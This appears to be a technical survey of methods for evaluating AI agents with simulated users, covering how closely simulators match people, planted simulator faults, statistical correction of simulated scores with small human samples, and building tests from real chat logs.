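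UserLM came closest to people on most of realsim's measures. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained it to produce the user's side of a conversation because they had found that better assistants make worse simulated users. In simulated conversations about coding and mathematics, GPT-4o's performance fell from 74.6% to 57.4% when UserLM played the user. The lower score is not necessarily closer to GPT-4o's performance with people, because poor role-playing by a simulated user can also lower a score. Zhou and colleagues suspect this happened on τ-bench.

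The realsim result also has a weakness, because UserLM was trained on WildChat, one of the two collections that supplied realsim's dialogues. Liu and colleagues expected this to help UserLM. It probably does best in conversations like those it was trained on, in which people use a general-purpose chatbot for their own ends.

UserLM's settings also limit the length of its messages. Liu and colleagues followed its developers' advice and had it rewrite any message shorter than 3 words or longer than 25. People averaged about 21 words per message, so many of their messages must have been longer than UserLM's limit.

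The emotions expressed by UserLM also did not vary with the subject as people's did. People expressed sadness more often when writing songs and poems than when choosing brand names, but UserLM did not. The simulated users' apparent knowledge matched people's relatively poorly in general health, where people's questions revealed more specific knowledge. Developers of health chatbots should therefore run their own comparison of simulated and human conversations, especially since people increasingly use such chatbots to assess symptoms (Matos, Buege and colleagues, 2026, *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence*).

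### Keeping one person's goals and requirements

Simulated users can resemble people as a group even if each one stops pursuing its original goal. The UCLA and Arena researchers tested for this in sessions where an agent makes something for a user, such as an app or an image. A model reads a real session and writes a profile of the person's goal, requirements, style and reasons for stopping. The simulated user then starts a new session with the person's original opening message and follows the profile.

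In one session, a person wanted a business card as an image and repeatedly asked for 8K resolution. The simulated user noticed that the agent's image had a much lower resolution but approved it as good enough for WhatsApp, a concession the person had never made.

In another session, a gamer with no coding experience wanted an app that draws a gunsight over a game. When it failed, the gamer wrote things like "yea dude its just like not updating". The simulated user instead told the agent which line of code was wrong and how to fix it. When GPT-5.6 Terra simulated the user, messages contained code about 3.5 times as often as in people's sessions.

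A person's goal can be hard to identify. One beginner asked for help starting a YouTube channel on any topic in high demand. After some suggestions, the person chose alternate history, while the simulated user chose internet mysteries. The researchers' judge rated this a major change of goal, but two earlier measures gave the simulated user full marks. Full marks are defensible because the person had no topic in mind at the start and might have chosen differently with another agent.

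The profile can contain mistakes. One person asked for speech software that runs on an ordinary processor, and the agent picked two programs. The profile listed those programs as the person's requirements, so a new agent that chose equally good alternatives could seem to fail.

### Reacting to a bad system

A simulated user has to react differently to good and bad chatbots, or both will get similar scores. For *ConvApparel*, Meshi and colleagues built a good shopping chatbot and a deliberately bad one, which had a weaker search engine and instructions to misinterpret requests slightly and dwell on trivia. They randomly assigned one fifth of the shopping tasks to the bad chatbot. Immediately after each task, shoppers rated how they had felt at each turn. Average frustration was 0.16 with the bad chatbot and 0.06 with the good one, and average satisfaction was 0.23 with the bad chatbot and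 0.38 with the good one.

Meshi and colleagues used these two chatbots to test simulated shoppers on a system unlike any the shoppers had learned from. They gave the example-based and trained shoppers only conversations with the good chatbot, then had them talk to the bad one. Both showed more frustration, asked for clarification more often and accepted fewer recommendations, as people had. Their reactions were closer to people's than the prompted shopper's were. The example-based shopper also adapted well when moved from the bad chatbot to the good one.

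The trained detector identified nearly all of these simulated conversations as artificial, so a simulated user can react sensibly to a bad system without sounding human. But the experiment tested only one kind of bad chatbot. A simulated shopper that reacts sensibly to irrelevant trivia may still tolerate a chatbot that repeats itself or confidently gives false information.

Satisfaction is also difficult to measure. A judge model's estimates correlated only weakly with the shoppers' own ratings (0.165), as did those of human observers who read the transcripts (0.155). The judge and the observers agreed with each other much more (0.579). Agreement between a judge and outside readers is therefore poor evidence that either one's estimates reflect how the user felt, and developers should ask the users themselves.

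### Ranking systems as people do

SimulatorArena, by Dou and colleagues, tests whether assistants get the same ratings with simulated users as they do with people. It contains 909 conversations between 107 people and nine assistants, about half on mathematics tutoring and half on writing a document. The participants chose their own problem or topic and afterwards rated the assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then simulated each participant in a new conversation with the same assistant, which a GPT-4o judge rated.

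Dou and colleagues compared a simulated user that knew only the task with one that also had a profile of the person. In the tutoring task, the most successful profile described how the student interacts, for example by giving short answers or asking for clarification. In the writing task, it also included the person's writing style and preferences for the document. The table gives the rank correlation between simulated and human ratings at three levels of detail.

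| | Tutoring: no profile | Tutoring: profile | Writing: no profile | Writing: profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual conversations | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 27 groups | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Nine assistants | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

The main results, 0.77 and 0.70, are for the 27 groups, each of which pairs an assistant with one of three difficulty levels or one of three document types. These results look good, especially given how little the simulated user cost. A tutoring conversation cost $5.33 with a person and $0.09 with the simulated user, and a writing conversation cost $6.50 and $0.10.

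But the correlation of 0.77 is imprecise because it comes from only 27 groups. A standard approximation converts a correlation r into z = ½ ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)), and the 95% margin of error for z is 1.96 ÷ √(n − 3), where n is the number of groups. For r = 0.77 and n = 27, z is 1.02 ± 0.40, which converts back to a correlation between 0.55 and 0.89. This range is probably too narrow, because the calculation assumes the groups are independent, but each assistant appears in three of them.

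For a developer choosing the best assistant, the relevant figures are in the bottom row of the table, where profiles help less or not at all. In tutoring, the simulated user ranked the nine assistants slightly better without a profile. In writing, the rank correlation with a profile was only 0.37. It may be low mainly because people's average ratings of seven of the nine assistants were between 8.45 and 8.82, too close to give a reliable order. The ordinary correlation, which takes the size of the ratings into account, was 0.93 for the same nine assistants, but much of that is probably due to one very poor assistant, which people rated 5.92.

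Profiles may not be necessary for writing. A simulated user with no profile but with a target range for message length reached 0.71 across the 27 groups.

The judge also causes some of the disagreement. When GPT-4o rated the original human conversations, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.83 for tutoring and 0.89 for writing, so even a perfect simulated user might not have scored much higher with this judge.

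### Profiles from the conversations used for the check

GPT-4o wrote each profile from the same conversation that the simulated user then had to reproduce. This is a serious problem for the correlations of 0.77 and 0.70. Suppose a student becomes discouraged and keeps asking for explanations because the tutor explains badly. The profile then describes someone who gets discouraged and often asks for explanations. The simulated student behaves this way with the same tutor, and the judge gives the tutor a low rating. The simulated and human ratings agree partly because the profile contained the student's reaction to that tutor.

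The best tutoring profiles covered this kind of behaviour, including confidence, emotion and requests for clarification. Dou and colleagues offer another explanation, that these traits shape a tutoring conversation more than writing style does, and both explanations could be true.

A fairer test would take a profile from one conversation and use it to predict how the same person rates a different assistant. SimulatorArena's participants averaged more than six conversations per task, so its data may be enough for this. When Dou and colleagues used their simulated users to compare 18 assistants, they gave every assistant the same set of profiles. No assistant was at a disadvantage because its own users had been dissatisfied, but the reported correlations do not measure how well this arrangement works.

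### Planting faults to test the checks

The checks may miss a bad simulated user. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* planted ten faults, one at a time, and compared each faulty session with a normal one that had the same starting point and agent, using measures adapted from four earlier studies. A set of measures counted as detecting a fault if at least one of them reliably scored the faulty sessions lower.

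| Planted fault | SimulatorArena | VISTA | SWE-Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours one agent | No | No | No |
| Remains dissatisfied whatever the agent does | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Approves broken work | Yes | No | No |
| Stops early | No | No | Yes |
| States every requirement at the start | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pursues a different goal | No | Yes | No |
| Forgets its requirements | No | No | Yes |
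| Writes in a different style | Yes | No | Yes |
| Switches to another language | Yes | Yes | No |
| Helps the agent fix its code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total detected | 6 | 5 | 6 |

The fourth set, the behavioural part of Zhou and colleagues' User-Sim Index, detected none of the faults, partly because the criterion was strict and the samples were small. When the simulated user changed its writing style, the index fell in 91% of the samples, but detection required about 97.5%. The criterion was lenient in other respects, since a set needed only one measure to detect a fault, even if others moved the wrong way. For example, SimulatorArena's measure of writing style detected simulated users who approve broken work, although its rating of the interaction rose by about one point out of ten.

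All four sets missed favouritism, the fault most likely to cause a ranking error. A simulated user with this fault excuses one agent's errors, accepts imperfect work from it and gives it warmer feedback. In any single conversation, the simulated user looks like an easily satisfied customer. To find the fault, a developer has to compare how the simulated user treats different agents and check the resulting ranking against people's.

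The researchers' set of measures includes such a comparison and detected all ten faults. But they chose both the faults and the measures, which makes the perfect score less impressive. For favouritism, agreement with the human ranking fell by 0.04 on their measure and 0.03 on SimulatorArena's. The first drop was statistically significant and the second narrowly missed significance, so the two measures performed almost equally. None of the ten faults makes the simulated user misunderstand the agent, although people's mistakes caused many of the failures in τ-bench conversations.

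The measures of group behaviour improved when the simulated user stopped early, because it normally talked for longer than people do and the shorter sessions were closer to theirs in length. A separate measure of whether the user kept its requirements detected this fault, but only narrowly.

### Six simulated users compared

The researchers then applied their measures to six simulated users, using 351 real sessions and nine agents. All scores are out of 100, and the overall score is the geometric mean of the other three.

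| Simulated user | Ranking of agents | Group behaviour | Individual goals and style | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile with Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 | 70 |
| SimulatorArena's method with GPT-5 mini | 57 | 79 | 74 | 69 |
| Profile with GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 | 64 |
| Profile with Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 | 61 |
| τ²-bench's method with GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
| MIMESIS-9B, trained as a user | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

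SimulatorArena's method ranked the agents most accurately, although Sonnet 5 imitated people more closely, both as a group and individually. Nine agents form 36 pairs, and the reported rank correlations of 0.67 and 0.44 mean that SimulatorArena's method ordered 30 pairs correctly and Sonnet 5 ordered 26 correctly. A difference of four pairs is too small to establish which is better at ranking.

The "right" order is also uncertain. It came from Claude Sonnet 4.6's labels of people's reactions (acceptance, correction, rejection and so on) in about 1,000 other human sessions per agent. The same model labelled the simulated users' reactions. If it mistakes sarcasm for praise, it will probably do so in both sets, and the two rankings will agree more than they should. The formula also counts the end of a session in the agent's favour, although people also leave when they give up.

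MIMESIS-9B received only a goal and the agent's messages, while the three profile-based users could also inspect the files the agent made. Its low scores may therefore reflect its lack of access to those files as well as its learned behavior.

### A minimal protocol

Suppose a shop wants to know whether it can use simulated customers to compare agents A and B. It needs conversations between people and three agents: A, B, and a third agent, C, that it has deliberately made worse. Before each conversation, the participant should write down what they want and what they would refuse to accept. The shop can then give the simulated customer these notes instead of a profile that may contain the person's reactions to the agent. After the conversation, the participant should say whether they got what they wanted.

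The shop should then divide the people into a tuning group and a checking group, keeping each person's conversations together so that one customer's habits don't appear in both. It can use the tuning group's conversations to write the prompt, choose example messages, train the simulated user or set limits on message length. The checking group supplies only the tasks and notes for the final comparison. If the shop changes the simulated user after seeing the results, it needs new people for the next check.

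For the final comparison, the simulated user attempts the checking group's tasks with all three agents, and the same rule or judge scores the simulated and human conversations. The shop should compare behaviour that could affect the agents, such as how soon customers give details, how often they make mistakes and what they do after an error. It should also compare the two halves of the checking group to see how much people differ. Someone should then read matched pairs of conversations and check each simulated customer against the person's notes.

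The results for the three agents might look like this (the figures are invented).

| | People | Simulated user 1 | Simulated user 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 64% | 75% | 67% |
| Agent B | 58% | 70% | 62% |
| Agent C, deliberately bad | 30% | 62% | 34% |

The agents rank in the same order with both simulated users as with people, so each simulated user has a perfect rank correlation. But simulated user 2 is the better choice, because the gap between agents B and C is 28 points with people and only 8 with simulated user 1, which apparently accepts bad work or makes up for it.

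Including agent C also reduces the number of human conversations the check needs. With 100 human conversations per agent, the margin of error on the difference between two agents is about 13 points. That is small enough to confirm that C is worse than B, but too large to confirm A's 6-point lead over B, which would take about 500 conversations per agent.

Finally, the shop should introduce a deliberate fault, for example by telling simulated user 2 to excuse agent A's mistakes, and then repeat the comparison. If its checks don't flag the change, they could not have ruled out the same bias in the original simulated user. The shop should repeat the whole check whenever the model behind the simulated user changes. It can also use the human results to correct the simulated scores statistically.

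## Correcting simulated scores with a small human sample

A shop can still use a simulated customer that makes its agent look too good. If it runs thousands of tasks with the simulated customer and repeats a random few hundred with people, it can use the difference between the two sets of scores on those few hundred tasks to correct the overall score. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for scientists who have many predictions but few careful measurements. Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues applied it to evaluating AI models in *AutoEval Done Right* (2024).

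Boyeau and colleagues used the method to correct a language model judge, so the model and a person assessed the same pair of answers. To correct a simulated user, the shop compares two separate conversations about the same task, one with a person and one with the simulated user. The formulas are the same, but the two conversations can also turn out differently by chance, so the simulated result predicts the human one less accurately.

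### The corrected success rate

Suppose the shop has 5,200 tasks. It runs all of them with the simulated customer and picks 200 at random for people to do too. The table shows how often the agent succeeded on those 200. (The figures are invented, but the gap is close to the largest one that Zhou and colleagues measured.)

| | Succeeds with simulated customer | Fails with simulated customer | Total |
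|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds with person | 122 | 6 | 128 |
| Fails with person | 38 | 34 | 72 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

On the tasks tested with both people and the simulated customer, the agent succeeded 64% of the time with people and 80% in simulation. On the other 5,000 tasks, it succeeded 78% of the time with the simulated customer. The simplest correction is to subtract the 16-point gap from 78%, which gives an estimated 62% success rate with people on those tasks.

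The shop can also get to 62% by starting from the human result. The simulated customer did two points better on the 200 tasks than on the rest, so those tasks were probably a little easier than average, and the shop lowers the 64% by two points. But the simulated results are an imperfect guide to difficulty, so it may be better to apply only part of those two points. The general formula is:

θ = Y + λ × (F − f)

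- θ is the corrected success rate.
- Y is the success rate with people on the paired tasks (64%).
- f is the simulated success rate on the same tasks (80%).
- F is the simulated success rate on the other tasks (78%).
- λ is the weight given to the simulated results.

A weight of 0 leaves the simulated scores out of the estimate, and a weight of 1 lowers the success rate by the full two points. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) shows how to calculate the weight that makes the estimate most precise. Here that weight is about 0.55, so the corrected success rate is 64 + 0.55 × (78 − 80) = 62.9%.

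### How precise the result is

The estimate would vary if the shop repeated the whole procedure with new tasks. Its variance is:

variance = (σ_Y² − 2λρσ_Yσ_f + λ²σ_f²) ÷ n + λ²σ_f² ÷ N

Here n is the number of paired tasks (200) and N is the number of other tasks (5,000). The standard deviations of individual results are σ_Y with people and σ_f with the simulated customer. Each result is either 0 or 1, so the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. This gives 0.48 for σ_Y and about 0.41 for σ_f. The correlation between the two results on the same task is ρ, about 0.5 in the table above.

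The weight that makes this variance smallest, and the variance it gives, are:

best λ = ρσ_Y ÷ ((1 + n/N) × σ_f)

smallest variance = (σ_Y² ÷ n) × (1 − ρ² ÷ (1 + n/N))

The first factor in the second line, σ_Y² ÷ n, is the variance of the human results alone. The standard error, which is the square root of the variance, is 3.4 points with people alone and 3.0 points with the best weight. Without simulation, the shop would need about 263 human conversations to get the standard error down to 3.0, so the simulation reduces it as much as about 63 extra human conversations would.

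The 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It runs from 57% to 71% with human data alone and from 57% to 69% with the correction. The uncorrected simulation gives a narrow interval of 77% to 79%, but it is about 15 points too high.

With a weight of 1, the variance of the paired differences equals the share of pairs that disagree minus the square of the gap, so the shop can work it out by counting. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives this exact formula in terms of a judge's error rates. In the table, 44 of the 200 pairs disagree and the gap is 0.16, so the variance is 0.22 − 0.16² = 0.194. Dividing by 200 and adding the small term for the 5,000 other tasks gives a standard error of 3.2 points. Using the best weight instead of 1 therefore accounts for about half of the improvement over people alone.

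### What determines the gain

The gain depends mainly on the correlation. This table keeps the other figures in the example unchanged.

| Correlation | Standard error | 200 human conversations are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 points | 200 |
| 0.3 | 3.2 points | 219 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 points | 263 |
| 0.7 | 2.5 points | 378 |

A constant bias does not affect the correction. If a judge rates every conversation one point too high, F and f both rise by one point, so the difference between them stays the same. The correction's usefulness depends on whether the simulated scores are higher on the tasks where the human scores are higher.

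When each task is scored as either success or failure, however, a simulated customer cannot add 14 points to every task. The average rises because the agent succeeds in simulation on some tasks that it fails with people, and those mismatches lower the correlation. If the agent succeeds 64% of the time with people and 78% with the simulated customer, the correlation cannot exceed 0.71, even if every task that works with a person also works in simulation. A level error can therefore reduce the gain from the correction, although it does not bias the corrected score.

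Adding more simulated tasks soon adds little. With 1,000 other tasks instead of 5,000, the 200 human conversations would be worth 253, and with an unlimited number they would be worth 267. At the prices in Dou and colleagues' tutoring study ($5.33 per conversation with a person, $0.09 with a simulated user), 5,000 simulated conversations cost about $450 and save about $336 worth of human ones. A team that runs the simulation only for this purpose would do better with 1,000.

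The shop can also run each simulated task several times and average the scores. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) recommends this because a language model's responses vary by chance. If two simulated runs of the same task have a correlation of 0.6, averaging five runs raises the correlation with the human result from 0.5 to 0.61. With five runs of each of 1,200 tasks, including the 200 paired ones, the estimate would be as precise as one from about 288 human conversations alone. A single run of each of 5,200 tasks would match only 263. The five-run design uses 6,000 simulated conversations, 15% more than the single-run design. The shop must use the same number of runs for paired and unpaired tasks.

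### When the correction is valid

The tasks given to people must be a random sample of the tasks the simulated customer does. If the shop gives people only the tasks that looked suspicious in simulation, the gap on those tasks will not represent the gap on the rest. The same problem arises if participants choose their own tasks or if the paired tasks come from a different source. Boyeau and colleagues warn that confidence intervals may then be wrong, and provide other versions of the method for some of these cases.

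Dropouts can also bias a random sample. If 20 of 200 people give up because the agent isn't helping them, and the shop discards their conversations, the human success rate will be too high. The shop should decide in advance how to score abandoned conversations. If it can't tell whether the agent caused someone to leave, it can calculate the success rate twice, once counting those conversations as failures and once excluding them.

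The simulated customer must also work the same way on every task. If the shop used the 200 human conversations to improve the prompt or build user profiles, the simulated customer would fit those tasks better than the other 5,000.

Running the same tasks repeatedly does not create new ones. With 30 runs of each τ-bench task, a developer has 4,950 simulated conversations but still only 165 tasks. Suppose people do 50 of the tasks and the shop wants to know how the agent would handle similar requests in general. N is then 115, the number of remaining tasks. With a correlation of 0.5, combining the 50 human conversations with the simulated ones gives about the same precision as 61 human conversations alone. Counting every repeat as a new task would raise that figure to 66 and make the confidence interval too narrow.

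If people do all 165 tasks, as in Zhou and colleagues' study, there are no remaining tasks whose difficulty the simulation could help estimate, so the human average is the best estimate. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a separate version of the method for a fixed set of cases, which suits a developer who only wants the score on a particular benchmark.

The correction also cannot make up for an unrepresentative human sample. If the participants only play customers from written instructions, the corrected score applies to such role-players and may not apply to real customers.

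### A limit on the savings

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a better method could often save at most half of the human work. Their result concerns a judge that marks each answer as a success or a failure. If the judge's agreement rate (how often its mark matches the correct one) is at least 50% but no higher than the true success rate of the model under evaluation, then ρ² is at most 0.5.

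With unlimited simulated data, the correction multiplies the effective size of the human sample by 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²), so this factor is at most 2. Dorner and colleagues also prove that no unbiased method can do better with the same information. They assume that the human labels are correct, that the sample is random, and that the method uses only the marks, not the content of the conversations.

An example shows why the limit is so low. Suppose a model succeeds on 900 of 1,000 tasks and a judge marks 100 tasks wrongly. In the best case, the judge catches all 100 failures and wrongly marks 100 successes as failures, so only half of the 200 failures it reports are real. The squared correlation between its marks and the true outcomes is then 0.44, so each human label is worth at most 1.8 labels used without the judge.

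High agreement between simulated and human results does not guarantee that simulation will reduce the amount of human testing needed. If an agent succeeds on 90% of tasks with people and on an unrelated 90% with a simulated user, the two results will match 82% of the time. The simulated success rate is unbiased, but the simulated results don't help predict which tasks the agent will fail with people, so just as much human testing is needed.

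The proof also covers simulated users, because it doesn't depend on what produces the proxy scores. Dorner and colleagues extend it to crowdworkers. But its condition must be checked in each case. In the shop's example, the simulated and human results agree on 156 of 200 tasks, or 78%, which is higher than the agent's 64% success rate. The theorem therefore doesn't apply, although the mismatch between the success rates happens to impose almost the same limit.

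If an agent succeeds with 90% of people, the limit applies unless the simulated result matches the human one on more than 90% of tasks. That level of agreement is hard to reach, since two people can get different results from the same agent on the same task. A newer model won't necessarily help, because stronger models don't reliably simulate customers more realistically.

Larger savings are possible when judging is much easier than doing the task. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it evaluates, Dorner and colleagues' limit rises from 2 to 4. A judge that only has to check whether an agent mentioned the return deadline might be that accurate.

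### Savings in practice

Measured savings in human labels have mostly stayed below the twofold limit. Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible saving for several judges on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and for GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench. When answers were marked only as success or failure, the saving exceeded a factor of 2 only when strong models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model.

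Boyeau and colleagues used about 16,000 human comparisons of 20 models from Chatbot Arena. They kept a few hundred of the human choices and had GPT-4o mini judge all the comparisons. Combining the two gave estimates as precise as a human sample 20% to 25% larger would have given alone. With other judges, the gain was 20% to 35%.

Human choices are still hard to predict, even with newer judges. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68% of about 55,000 comparisons between chatbots. If wins and losses were equally common and there were no ties, that agreement would mean a correlation of about 0.37 and a gain of at most 16%. To try to improve on this, the paper trains a program to predict which comparisons the judge will get right.

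In *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, Merad, Martinon and Raki (2026) tested the correction on 568 conversations between users and AI assistants. Experts had marked whether the assistant's behaviour posed a security risk, which it did in about 52.5% of cases. The judge's marks gave a rate of about 65.5% and had a correlation of 0.59 with the experts'. Merad and colleagues repeatedly hid all but 100 of the expert marks and estimated the rate from those and the judge's marks. The resulting confidence intervals contained the true rate about as often as they should, whereas intervals from the judge's marks alone almost always missed it. By the formula above, 100 expert marks combined with the judge's marks gave about as precise an estimate as 140 expert marks alone.

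### Choosing the tasks and the people

A simple random sample is valid, but it may by chance include too few difficult tasks or too few customers of a certain kind. The shop can prevent this by dividing the tasks into groups, called strata, and sampling at random within each. It then corrects the score in each stratum separately and averages the results according to each stratum's share of real requests:

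overall rate = sum over strata of (share of real requests) × (corrected rate in the stratum)

Domain and difficulty are obvious choices for strata. Zhou and colleagues recommend a human sample that covers every domain and includes both easier and harder tasks. If the simulation errs in opposite directions on hard and moderate tasks, as in *Lost in Simulation*, a single correction will be wrong for both. The shop can sort tasks by simulated success rate, but it should use separate runs to do so.

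The user's background also matters. Suppose speakers of a certain dialect make up 10% of the shop's customers. A random sample of 200 would include about 20 of them, and the standard error of their success rate would be about 11 points. To estimate that rate more precisely, the shop could recruit 60 dialect speakers and 140 other people. If the agent succeeds with 45% of the dialect speakers and 66% of the others, the overall rate, weighted by each group's share of customers, is 0.1 × 45 + 0.9 × 66 = 63.9%. Averaging all 200 conversations without weights would give 59.7%, because dialect speakers are 30% of the sample.

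Each group of users needs its own correction, even if the simulated customer is the same for all of them. But the shop cannot divide 200 conversations into many strata. Merad and colleagues advise at least about 50 human results in each stratum for the usual confidence intervals. For smaller samples, they recommend the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the existing data.

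The shop can also have people try more of the tasks whose simulated results are least certain, such as those that succeed in some runs and fail in others. It must then know each task's chance of selection and weight each result by the inverse of that chance, so a task with a 5% chance counts as 20 tasks and one with a 10% chance counts as ten.

If each person does several tasks, the results from the same person are not independent, because a patient person is likely to be patient every time. Twenty people who do ten tasks each therefore provide less information than 200 who do one each. When people do several tasks, the shop should calculate the standard error from each person's average.

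### Comparing two agents

To compare two agents, the shop should have people do the same tasks with both. Two people should do each task, one with each agent, since someone who has already done it would know what to expect. For every task, the shop subtracts agent B's result from agent A's, which gives 1, 0 or −1. It does the same with the simulated results and puts both sets of differences into the formula in place of the success rates.

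Suppose agent A succeeds on 64% of 200 tasks with people and agent B on 58%. If the two agents did different tasks, the standard error of the 6-point lead would be 4.9 points. If they did the same tasks and their results had a correlation of 0.3, it would be 4.1. If the simulated differences also had a correlation of 0.3 with the human ones, the correction would reduce it to 3.9. The 95% margin of error would then be 7.6 points, so the lead could still be due to chance.

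About 325 tasks would bring the margin down to 6 points, compared with about 500 conversations per agent without shared tasks or simulation. If the true lead were 6 points, the shop would still have only about an even chance of confirming it with 325 tasks. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 665 tasks. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with software for planning sample sizes.

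Measuring the gap between simulated and human scores for one agent and subtracting it from another agent's simulated score can give the wrong result, because the gap can change even when the judge and simulated user stay the same. Suppose a judge passes 20% of failed conversations and rejects 10% of successful ones. It will give an agent with a true success rate of 50% a score of 55%, and an agent with a true rate of 90% a score of 83%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) derives the true success rate above which a judge switches from overestimating to underestimating, which is 67% for this judge.

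*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* sets out when a comparison can rely on such an older correction. One condition is surrogacy, which holds if, once we know the simulated result, also knowing which agent produced it does not help us predict the human result. A rude agent would violate this condition if simulated customers put up with the rudeness but people hung up. The paper calls tests on language models' responses "correct only by assumption", and notes that the assumptions are hardest to justify where such tests would be most useful. Collecting new human conversations with each agent removes the need to assume surrogacy.

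### Reporting a corrected score

The shop should report the corrected score together with the figures behind it, for example:

| | Agent A |
|---|---|
| Simulated success, 5,000 unpaired tasks | 78% |
| Simulated success, 200 paired tasks | 80% |
| Success with people, 200 paired tasks | 64% |
| Correlation between paired results | 0.5 |
| Weight on the simulated results | 0.55 |
| Corrected success | 62.9% (95% interval: 57% to 69%) |

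The report should also state how the shop selected the tasks, who the human participants were, how many dropped out, and which model played the customer. It should give the number of different tasks separately from the number of conversations. When a test compares several agents, Zhou and colleagues advise reporting whether the agents' ranking and the main conclusions are the same with people as in simulation.

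The shop should fix the number of human conversations in advance. If it checks the result after every batch and stops as soon as agent A seems to be ahead, it will too often declare a winner when the agents are equally good. A shop that wants to keep checking, such as one that monitors its agent every week, can instead use a confidence sequence, a series of wider intervals that allows for repeated checks. Merad and colleagues' software can calculate one from corrected scores.

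## Building tests from real conversations

A shop whose chatbot already serves customers has thousands of real conversations in its logs. Real people wrote the customers' side, and it contains the typing mistakes, half-explained problems and changes of mind that language models tend to leave out when they generate test conversations. But those customers were replying to the old chatbot, and the shop wants to know how a new one would do.

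### From a log to a test

OpenAI built such tests for *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, in which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Software removed identifying details before the tests began, and the researchers published only overall rates. They used conversations only from users who let OpenAI improve its models with their data, and they left out temporary chats, business accounts and anything with an attached file. The results may therefore not hold for the excluded groups, for example people who upload documents.

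Removing personal data can break a task. If a shop blanks out Yusuf Rossi's name and postcode, the agent cannot find his order. The shop should replace the real details with invented ones and make the same change in its copy of the database. Someone should also read a sample of the edited conversations, because a customer who mentions a village, a rare illness and a job may be identifiable without a name.

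The next decision is whether to sample messages or conversations. Williams and colleagues drew user messages at random, which gives long conversations more weight. Suppose a shop has 90 conversations with one customer message each and ten conversations with ten messages each. The ten long conversations contain 100 of the 190 messages, so more than half of the test would come from a tenth of the conversations. Sampling messages is right for estimating how often a reply goes wrong. To estimate how many customers have a bad experience, the shop should sample conversations.

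OpenAI also keeps a set of "challenging prompts", real messages to which earlier models responded badly. In its system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's tests) for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI warns that error rates on this set do not represent average traffic. GPT-5.4 produced forbidden sexual content in 6.7% of its replies to the relevant challenging prompts, but in about 0.11% of its replies to ChatGPT users.

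The system under test takes over after one of the customer's messages, and the developer must hide the rest of the original conversation from it, since the rest may contain the answer. An early takeover tests whether the system asks the right questions, and a later one tests whether it uses what the customer has already said.

An agent also needs the database as it was at that moment. If Rossi's exchange has already gone through, the correct action is no longer possible. Williams and colleagues faced a harder version of this problem with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, in which an agent may run hundreds of commands. They had another model simulate the result of each command. At first, a judge shown a real and a simulated continuation mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator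 could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past commands with their results, and read-only network services.

Logs don't come with correct answers. For a refund, a person can work out the right amount from the shop's policy. For other requests, a judge can look for specific faults. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5 Thinking check each reply for 20 faults, such as lying about a tool's output. A judge can also compare the new reply with the original. In *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026), an automatic evaluator scored the best models' replies higher than the originals in roughly 42% to 46% of cases and lower in only a small fraction.

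The customer's next message can also show what was wrong with the old reply. Liu and colleagues had a model label such feedback. In one of their examples, a user who needs help looking after three boys aged four to eight asks for a game for two. The user then objects that the chatbot's suggestion is hard for a four-year-old. The user had given the boys' ages in the opening message, so a developer can fairly require the new chatbot to suggest a game that a four-year-old can play.

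### What the public collections contain

Developers without their own logs can start from public ones such as WildChat, which has about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to the release of their chats (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*). In Sheahan and Carroll's sample, about 67% of the conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting.

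LMSYS-Chat-1M contains another million conversations, which visitors to Chatbot Arena and a related demo site had with 25 models in 2023. Many of the visitors had come to try out the models.

Both collections leave out people who would never visit such a site, and they probably contain few conversations that people wanted to keep private. They also predate today's agents, so they have almost nothing like Rossi's exchange. A shop can learn from them how people phrase requests to a chatbot, but not what its own customers need. (Models may also have trained on both.)

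### When the customer's next message no longer fits

Suppose a customer writes that her kettle won't switch off. The old chatbot asked whether the lid was fully closed, and she replied, "Yes, it clicks shut." The new chatbot asks when she bought the kettle. If the test gives the new chatbot her recorded reply, the conversation stops making sense, and the chatbot may lose marks for a confused response.

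*Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) calls a test static if the system's replies don't affect what the user says next. Developers can avoid or accept this problem in three ways.

| Design | What comes from the customer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Replay one turn: the system reads the old conversation and writes one reply | Every customer message up to that point | The old chatbot's replies are part of the history, and the test ends after one reply |
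| Replay all turns: the system answers each recorded message in order | All the messages | Later messages may answer questions that the system never asked |
| Extract a scenario: a simulated user pursues the customer's goal | The goal, and perhaps the opening message | A model writes the rest |

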